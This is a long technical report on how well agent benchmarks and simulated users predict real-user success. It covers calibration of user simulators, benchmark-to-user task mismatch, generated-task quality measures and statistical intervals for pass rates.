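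$$\text{USI} = \frac{D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100\,(1 - \text{ECE}) + \text{Eval}}{6}$$

The four $D$ terms compare behaviour in communication style, information shared, clarification and reactions to errors. ECE is the calibration error, and Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings. Each $D$ term is an average over several features. If a feature has the value $m$ for the simulator and $h$ for people, its score is:

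$$100 \times \frac{2\min(m, h)}{m + h}$$

GPT-4o therefore scores 7 for short messages (1.0% against 29.0%) and 48 for polite ones (49.0% against 15.3%).

People score 92.7 on the index when the researchers compare groups of them with one another. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scores 76.0. Most of the difference comes from style, where DeepSeek-V3.1 scores 45.1 and people score 87.4, and from the ratings. Their calibration scores are close, at 88.1 and 91.9, so an index of 76 doesn't mean that a quarter of the agent's success is false.

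The index is a poor guide for choosing a simulator to predict success rates, so a developer with that goal should look at calibration error alone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores only 60.3 on the index, but its calibration error is 0.081, the same as the error between groups of people and lower than DeepSeek-V3.1's 0.119.

The index may also miss the behaviour that matters most here. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues deliberately spoiled simulators, for example by making them state all their requirements at the start or approve broken work, and checked whether various measures gave lower scores to sets of the resulting conversations. The behavioural part of the index ranked a normal set above a spoiled one 61% of the time when the simulator stated everything early and 55% of the time when it approved broken work, compared with 50% for guessing. These conversations were about making things such as websites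 and images, so the index might do better on the customer-service tasks it was designed for.

Giving a simulator a more human personality doesn't reliably help either. Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually and show frustration. Its first messages then contained less information, but its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) reused 483 of the human conversations, in which the agent succeeded 61% of the time. With GPT-5.4 Mini as a plain simulator, the agent's success rate differed from that by 9 points. One set of personas made the same model much harder for an AI judge to distinguish from a person, but increased the error to 22 points. The paper's own method reduced the error for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite from 21 points to 12.

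### Which tasks and which speakers

The choice of user simulator can change a score as much as a new version of the agent. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran τ-bench's 115 retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent and four models simulating the user. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each figure is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of more than three points, so the true difference could be several points larger or smaller than the measured nine.

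They then chose 18 tasks for people to attempt. To vary the difficulty, they ran each candidate task five times with GPT-4o as both the agent and the simulated user, and picked three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. This selection fixed the agent's success rate in the simulated runs at 50%. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time.

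This overall difference is small, but the simulator understated success on the hardest tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. On the hardest tasks, which the agent never completed with the simulator, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On moderately difficult tasks, which it completed in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

Part of the first result is probably due to chance. An agent with a 30% chance of completing a task will fail five times in a row 17% of the time, and selecting tasks with no successes picks out such unlucky runs. The second result is harder to explain by chance. The agent averaged 67.8% across all retail tasks, so luck alone would more often make a group of tasks with a 60% success rate look too hard than too easy. However, the second result is based on only three tasks.

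The difficulty levels are also unstable. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulator to be less polite and repeated the five runs, 11 of the 18 tasks changed level, which they interpret as sensitivity to the prompt. But if an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on a task, two sets of five runs will produce different numbers of successes about 75% of the time, even with the same prompt. A fairer comparison would choose the tasks first, then run each one many more times with the simulator.

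The differences between groups of speakers rest on more data. Seshadri and colleagues compared White participants who mostly spoke Standard American English with Black participants who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English (AAVE):

| Participants in the United States | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| AAVE | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
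| Standard American English, aged 55 or over | 52.1% | 14.5 points |
| AAVE, aged 55 or over | 33.4% | 20.5 points |

The simulated success rate of 50% is about right on average for the first group but about 11 points too high for AAVE speakers. The difference between the dialect groups remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Their design can't separate the effect of dialect from that of other differences between the groups, and the oldest AAVE group had only 22 participants. Among people aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria, success rates ranged from 43.5% to 46.2%, and the differences between countries weren't significant.

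Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators to find out who caused each failure. They blamed the user alone in 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulators. Some of these people may have been confused in ways that an agent should be able to handle. Others may have skipped part of a script they didn't care about, in which case the human success rate would underestimate the agent's success with real customers.

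### Simulators that push back too much

Simulators are no longer always too agreeable. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took real conversations with chatbots in which the assistant had either disagreed or agreed with something the user believed. She compared the user's real reply with what a simulator wrote at the same point:

| Who replies | Pushes back after disagreement | Pushes back after agreement |
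|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

The real-user row uses the full set of conversations, and the Claude rows use a sample of 200. GPT-6 Luna pushed back equally often in both cases, but much more often when another model judged the assistant's position to be wrong. In one conversation, the assistant agreed with the user's mistaken argument about black holes, and Luna corrected the argument it was supposed to be defending. A simulator like this fact-checks the agent, which an ordinary user might not do.

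These results come from general chats rather than customer-service tasks, so they don't contradict the older ones. But a new simulator may make a test easier in some ways and harder in others, so a developer can't assume it will make the test easier.

A simulated user can seem real and still judge an agent's work poorly. *SWE-Together* (2026) had four annotators compare real and simulated users of coding agents, and they mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, close to chance. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues give an example of a failure that this kind of test may miss. A user wanted a logo and banner for a video channel. One agent delivered image files and another only instructions for making them elsewhere, but the simulated user called both results perfect.

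### What developers ask for during a session

The JetBrains researchers Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, avoided simulating users by starting from logs. They analysed 4,782 sessions, with about 14,000 messages, in which software engineers used a coding agent at work. They compared the requests with those in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark that gives the agent one detailed description of a change and tests the resulting code:

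| Request | SWE-Bench Pro | JetBrains users |
|---|---|---|
| New feature | 54.7% | 18.9% |
| Bug fix | 39.1% | 25.9% |
| Anything else | 6.2% | 55.2% |

The last row includes requests to explain code, plan a change, review work or run a command. Language models assigned the labels, and three of them agreed with one another on 76.1% of messages on average, so the small categories are uncertain. But the difference between 6% and 55% is far too large to come from labelling errors.

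Slinko and colleagues measure the match between a benchmark and its users with the TaskFlow Alignment Score (TFAS). It compares three distributions: the number of messages in a session ($L$), the types of request ($T$), and which type follows which ($R$). For each one, let $P$ be the distribution among users, $Q$ the one in the benchmark, and $M$ the average of the two. Then:

$$S = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left( P_i \log_2 \frac{P_i}{M_i} + Q_i \log_2 \frac{Q_i}{M_i} \right)$$

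$$\text{TFAS} = 100 \times (S_L \times S_T \times S_R)^{1/3}$$

Each $S$ is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. For example, features and fixes make up 94% of the benchmark's requests and 45% of users' requests. If all other requests are grouped into a second type, the formula gives $S_T = 0.77$, which may seem high for such different mixes. This value doesn't mean that 77% of requests match, so the score is best used to compare versions of a benchmark.

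The score multiplies its three parts, so a zero in any part makes the whole score zero. SWE-Bench Pro scores zero because all its tasks have one message, while Slinko and colleagues chose only sessions with at least three messages as their target. But 50.9% of the JetBrains sessions had just one message. If the target included all the sessions, the length part would be about 0.70 instead of zero. A single complete request is therefore a reasonable test of many real sessions, though not of the longest third.

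The target also depends on the product. The same researchers found clearly different mixes in three public collections of coding sessions. Planning and running commands dominate one collection, so a benchmark that matches JetBrains users may not suit users of another agent.

### Splitting one request into three messages

To test whether the number of messages affects success, Slinko and colleagues had a model split each SWE-Bench Pro request into three messages. Together, the messages had to keep every requirement and add none, and each had to give the agent something it could act on. This worked for 700 of the 731 public tasks. Four models attempted each task both as a single request and as three messages, and the researchers used the benchmark's original tests to grade the final code.

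Splitting roughly doubled the cost of running the agents but didn't consistently change how many tasks they completed. Some models did slightly better and others slightly worse, and most of these differences were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. Adding questions about the code raised the alignment score from 59.6 to 77.8 but also had no stable effect on success.

This is good evidence that a mismatch between a benchmark and its users doesn't always inflate the score. The original format was clearly different from the longer sessions, yet it gave about the same success rate as the split format. A developer who only wanted to know how many changes the agent could complete would have gained little from the extra work of testing the split format, but one who relied on the original format to set a price would have underestimated the cost by half.

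Each model attempted each form only three times, and the researchers report no significance tests. If the two forms led to different outcomes on 20% of the 700 tasks, a comparison of single runs would have a margin of error of about three points. A small effect could therefore have gone undetected, but a drop of 20 points would have been obvious.

Other studies also found that models do worse when users reveal requirements gradually. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), models averaged 90% when they received the whole instruction at once and 65% when it arrived in pieces. They tended to answer too early, guess the missing details and hold on to their wrong answers. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the drop to models misreading what the user wants, and reports that rewriting the user's messages recovers much of the lost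 performance. Training may also help. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), Chen, Wu and Leskovec trained small models to reach between 92% and 100% of their single-message performance, but they report that leading models still had the problem.

The coding agents may have avoided it because each message gave them a complete piece of work, and they could inspect and test the code before the next message arrived. The doubled cost fits this explanation, since the agents may have maintained their success rate by doing more work. If so, they could fail more often under a strict spending limit.

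Slinko and colleagues also fixed all three messages in advance, so no user withdrew a requirement or objected to what the agent had built. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) includes such reactions by replaying 89 recorded coding sessions with a simulator that adapts to the new agent. Which of five models performed best depended on how users specified and developed their requests. When 16 people replayed their own sessions, 14 of them changed their ranking of the models.

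## Building or repairing a benchmark so that its score can be interpreted

Most developers will keep using generated tasks, often for good reasons. A program that writes a request can also work out the correct answer, which avoids the expert annotation that limited ChinaTravel's size. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) cites a set of 510 legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million to label. By contrast, *BENCHAGENTS* (Butt, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to generate two benchmarks of 2,000 tasks each, one about scheduling meetings and one about writing.

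A company can also share generated requests when its customers' messages are too private to publish, and it can produce as many examples of a rare request as it needs. *SentinelBench* (2026) tests agents that watch a website until something happens. It uses invented sites because the event has to happen on schedule in every run. This also keeps test traffic off real websites.

Generating tasks also lets developers control their difficulty. *TravelEval* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes groups of requests that share core details and differ only in the traveller's preferences and constraints. Trip length therefore can't explain why an agent passes the easy version and fails the hard one, though it could in HiMAP-Travel's difficulty tiers.

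Generated tasks still need checking. In BENCHAGENTS, 93% of the meeting tasks and 73% of the writing tasks passed a check for solvability. A language model checked the writing tasks, and its judgments matched those of human annotators only 76% of the time.

### TREK, a hard benchmark on invented data

*TREK* (Qi, Zhang et al., 2026) presents a travel benchmark in which only the cities and airports are real. Scripts generated 212,530 fictional flights, hotels, attractions and rental cars, with consistent prices, routes and opening hours. Another script filled in sentence templates to produce 800 requests. Of these, 533 have a solution, and each comes with a reference plan that gets full marks from the scoring program. An agent's failure on one of these 533 therefore can't be blamed on an impossible request, as it might be with ChinaTravel's human-written requests.

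The other 267 requests are impossible, either because a flight or named place doesn't exist or because the budget is too low. The agent must give the right reason. An agent that always gave up would fail every solvable request, so TREK avoids the weakness of TravelBench's unsolvable subset.

GPT-5.6 produced a fully correct plan for 46.2% of the solvable requests. The median for the 15 agents was 6.6%, and the lowest score was zero. The newest models of late 2026 might do much better, but these results show that templated tasks on invented data can be very hard.

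Most of GPT-5.6's failures involved needs that the request only implied. A request can name up to three kinds of traveller, such as "elderly travelers" or "photography", and the marking program checks the answer against a list of suitable facilities for each. GPT-5.6 failed this check on 53.7% of the tasks it applied to, and failed no other check more than 13.3% of the time. It passed all the checks on travel times and opening hours in 86.3% of tasks, so without the facility lists its score could have been from 46% to 86%.

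Qi and colleagues based the traveller types on surveys and other published evidence, but they chose facilities that a program could check. Their published rules require onboard Wi-Fi in a business traveller's rental car and "remote shooting support" in a photographer's. A hotel for a disabled traveller needs only one facility from a list, so Braille signs would be enough even for someone in a wheelchair. The benchmark therefore fails some plans that real travellers would accept and passes some that they would reject.

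The requests also differ from real ones in other ways. One asks for a three-day trip "for disabled traveler, foodie, and photography". Half of the solvable requests have a budget 2% to 10% above the cost of the cheapest valid plan, a cost that a real traveller wouldn't know. Qi and colleagues count an average of 9.9 constraints per request, but six of these appear in every request (the number of people, the budget, the number of days and three flight details), so only about four vary. The benchmark is a good test of whether an agent can build a consistent plan in a controlled world, but nobody has measured how its score relates to success with users.

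### The repair procedure

To make a score informative about users, a developer can repair the benchmark in six steps:

1. Name the users. "Travellers" is too broad. A useful definition includes a product, a language and a period.
2. Draw a random sample of their requests, including those that no program can check yet. Set aside a random third and don't use it to build the benchmark.
3. Annotate the rest and compare them with the benchmark. Count the constraints in each request, list the missing combinations, and measure how often pairs of constraints occur together.
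4. If the benchmark has enough tasks of every common type, reweight its score. Otherwise, resample existing tasks or generate new ones to match users' requests.
5. Run the agent on the requests set aside in step 2 and compare its pass rate with the benchmark score.
6. Publish the pass rate and number of tasks for each type, or cell, along with the average.

The sample has to be random because choosing requests for variety, or for difficulty as Li and colleagues did for LiveAgentBench, changes the mix.

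Making a benchmark's questions more like those of real users can also make it easier to pass without much ability. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compares generated questions for a document search system with questions that people wrote in a survey. The generated questions covered the whole collection, while people mostly asked about a few pages, such as class schedules and exam deadlines. A system that always returned the five most popular pages scored 0.545 on people's questions and 0.233 on the generated ones. The shortcut test is therefore worth repeating after the repair. Nearly half of people's questions needed live information or a refusal, which standard generated questions don't test.

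### Generating requests that match

The simplest way to make synthetic requests match real ones is to copy the structure of whole user requests. The developer picks a user request at random, keeps its combination of constraints, changes the cities, dates and amounts, and has a model write the result in the style of users' messages. This preserves how many constraints each request has and which ones occur together, whereas drawing each constraint separately would lose the links between them. It can't produce combinations missing from the sample, so the developer still needs to estimate what share of user requests have such combinations.

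Discarding tasks without a solution can make the benchmark's mix of tasks stop matching that of users' requests. Suppose half of the generated requests have two constraints and half have six, and 95% of the first group and 60% of the second have a solution. After the impossible ones are discarded, 61% of the remaining requests have two constraints. To avoid this, the developer can replace each discarded task with a solvable one of the same type. If users often ask for impossible things, the benchmark should also include some impossible tasks, with a clear explanation as the correct answer.

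When a model writes constraints by looking at a finished answer, it can include details that few real users would know in advance. For one writing task in *UNSPECIFIC* (Sharma, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 Mini read a news article and listed 39 constraints that the article met, such as starting with high-school students walking out of class across Alaska. Two judges compared such constraints with ones written by people, and found the human-written ones more natural 59% of the time and the generated ones 36%.

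Sharma and colleagues then had the model list only constraints that two similar articles both met, such as starting with students at a protest. Another run of the model wrote a separate article without seeing the list, and the model replaced any constraint that this article met. The judges now preferred the generated constraints 48% of the time and the human-written ones 41%, although a lead this small could be due to chance.

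GPT-5 Mini met 89.7% of the original constraints, 95.1% of the broad ones before the replacements, and 78.2% of the final ones. The broad constraints were easier than the originals, so the broader wording doesn't explain the lower final rate. More than half of the broad constraints were so easy that an article met them by accident.

The developer of a travel benchmark can use the same test by deleting a constraint from a request and checking whether the agent's plan still meets it. If it usually does, the constraint adds to the number of constraints in the request but hardly tests the agent. However, real users also state easy constraints, so replacing them all would make the benchmark harder than real use.

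### SynAE's measures of quality

Wang, Maddi and colleagues (2026), in *SynAE*, offer a set of measures for comparing generated agent tasks with real ones. They cover three properties:

- Validity is the share of tasks whose reference tool calls or answers do what the user asked. By default, a language model judges this.
- Fidelity is the similarity between the two sets, including their wording, the tools they require and how well agents do on them.
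- Diversity is the variety within the generated set.

Two of the fidelity measures are especially relevant to whether a score overstates capability. Task difficulty difference is the average gap between agents' success rates on real and generated tasks. For $h$ agents with success rates $s_j$, it is:

$$\text{TDD} = \frac{1}{h}\sum_{j=1}^{h}\left|s_j^{\text{real}} - s_j^{\text{gen}}\right|$$

The other measure, despite being called ranking divergence, is the correlation between the agents' rankings on the two sets, so 1 means that the order is the same. Suppose three agents pass 60%, 50% and 40% of real tasks, but 80%, 70% and 60% of generated ones. The ranking measure is 1, while the difficulty difference is 20 points. The generated set would be fine for choosing an agent but would overstate how often that agent succeeds on real tasks.

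Wang and colleagues tested these measures with three models of one to eight billion parameters. Two sets that are equally hard for small models may differ in difficulty for a strong one, so a developer should compare them using agents close in ability to the one under test.

Making a benchmark more diverse can also make it less representative of users' tasks. One of SynAE's diversity measures is the entropy of the task types, which is highest when all types are equally common. An even mix can badly understate how often an agent succeeds with users, as in the earlier example with 100 types.

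To show how a repair might go, Wang and colleagues took a set of conversations about tourist attractions and removed 90% of the examples for half of the attraction types. They then tried to restore the variety:

| Version | Validity | Fidelity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set with examples removed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Attraction types swapped in the text | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| New conversations from Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
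| New conversations from GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.70 |

The original set had a diversity of 0.72. Swapping words was quick, but it produced conversations in which the user asked for sport and the assistant offered museums or concerts. GPT-4o-mini gave the best overall result.

The table also shows a limit of fidelity. The damaged set scores a perfect 1.00, apparently because the comparison treats it as the real data. If a developer's sample of users is skewed, high fidelity only means that the generated tasks have the same skew.

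### Using the requests set aside

Good scores on these measures don't replace a test on real requests. *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data* (2025) reports large biases in estimates from synthetic data alone, in tasks such as detecting politeness or political stance. Adding synthetic data to human labels helped, in the best cases as much as having over 50% more labels. *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (Bashari, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method that falls back on the real data when the synthetic data are poor.

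With 300 user requests set aside and 1,000 generated ones, the difference between their pass rates has a margin of error of about six points when both rates are near 50%. A gap of 15 points would mean the repair had missed something important. The developer can look for the cause, but should set aside a fresh sample of user requests before testing the next version. Otherwise, the developer will gradually fit the benchmark to those 300 requests.

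If a language model grades the results, people should grade a random sample as well. Suppose the judge passes 70% of 1,000 runs. On a separate random sample of 100 runs, it passes 70 and people pass 58. The corrected pass rate is:

$$0.70 + (0.58 - 0.70) = 0.58$$

This is a simple form of prediction-powered inference, which *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) extends to common statistical tests. The correction removes the judge's average bias, but it doesn't make the result very precise. If the judge and people disagree on 16 of the 100 runs, the margin of error is about eight points, compared with ten for the human grades alone.

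This step is necessary even when a judge agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations with numerical ratings, the risk of finding a false difference between systems was greatest when agreement was almost perfect.

### How many requests a rare combination needs

Suppose one request in 500 comes from a wheelchair user who wants a night train on a tight budget. A developer who collects 2,500 user requests can expect five such examples on average, but has only a 56% chance of getting at least five. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 4,600 requests.

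Five examples also say little about the agent's pass rate. If it passes four, the usual formula of 1.96 standard errors on either side gives an interval of 45% to 115%, which is impossible. If it passes all five, the formula gives exactly 100%, with no uncertainty. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval instead. For an observed pass rate $\hat p$ on $n$ tasks, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is:

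$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For four passes out of five, this gives 38% to 96%. For five out of five, it gives 57% to 100%. More examples narrow the interval slowly:

| Examples of the combination | User requests needed on average | Interval if 80% pass |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,500 | 38% to 96% |
| 15 | 7,500 | 55% to 93% |
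| 30 | 15,000 | 63% to 90% |
| 60 | 30,000 | 68% to 88% |

Arawjo's software, evalstats, reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, which is a sensible minimum for a cell that someone might quote separately.

Few developers can annotate 30,000 requests to learn about one combination. They can use the user sample to estimate how common the combination is and generate 60 tasks to estimate the pass rate. But if all 60 are variants of the same five requests, the agent may pass or fail similar tasks together, and the pass rate is more uncertain than the table indicates. The tasks should therefore differ in more than names and dates.

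Pooling several rare combinations gives enough real requests to check the generated tasks. For example, ten combinations with five user requests each provide 50 real examples to compare with 600 generated ones. If the agent passes 80% of the generated tasks and 50% of the real ones, the generated tasks are almost certainly too easy, because the 30-point gap is well above the margin of error of about 14 points.

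### Reading a published score

The following questions work for most agent benchmarks. The right-hand column applies them to GPT-5.6's 46.2% on TREK.

| Question | Answer for TREK |
|---|---|
| Which users should the score represent? | No particular group |
| Who wrote the requests? | A script, from templates |
| Who decided how common each type is? | The developers |
| Does every task have a known solution? | Yes, for the 533 tasks behind this score |
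| What counts as a pass, and who decides? | Every check must succeed, and a program does the marking |
| What help did the agent get? | Four search tools, a travel-time calculator and at most 15 searches or submissions |
| How uncertain is the score? | About 42% to 50%, from a single run |
| Can developers train on similar tasks? | Yes, the dataset is public |
| How does the agent do on user requests? | Nobody has tested this |

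Many papers leave some of these questions unanswered. Arawjo cites a review of over 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics.

### Signs that a repair has failed

If training raises an agent's score on generated tasks but not on held-out user requests, the agent has probably learned the tasks' template. But the size of the gain can be misleading. In *PlanningBench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 300 generated planning tasks. Its pass rate rose from 28.9% to 46.9% on TravelPlanner and from 86.8% to 93.2% on ChinaTravel's human-written requests.

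Failures fell by about half on the human-written requests and by only a quarter on TravelPlanner. The training may therefore have helped at least as much on the human-written requests, even though the gain on TravelPlanner is nearly three times as large, which looks like template learning. The comparison isn't very reliable, because the untrained model passed only 14.6% of ChinaTravel's easy synthetic requests. That is the reverse of the usual pattern, so the test conditions may have differed from those in other studies.

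A benchmark can also become outdated, because people ask for more once they learn what an agent can do and stop asking for things it gets wrong. *AlphaEval* (2026), which turns the requirements of seven companies into 94 tasks, argues that tests for products in use have to keep changing. A developer could draw 500 new requests every few months and recalculate the unseen share, or an alignment score like the one for coding sessions. If the unseen share rose from 4% to 10%, the benchmark would need new tasks. Running the old and new versions side by side for a while would show how much of any change in score comes from the change in tasks.

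Finally, a repair can remove the rare cases that matter most. If a developer draws 300 tasks in proportion to users' requests, a type of request that occurs once in 500 has a 55% chance of not appearing. If it is missing, the average score will be the same whether the agent can handle every such request or none. Rare requests where failure would be serious therefore need a set of tasks separate from the proportional sample.
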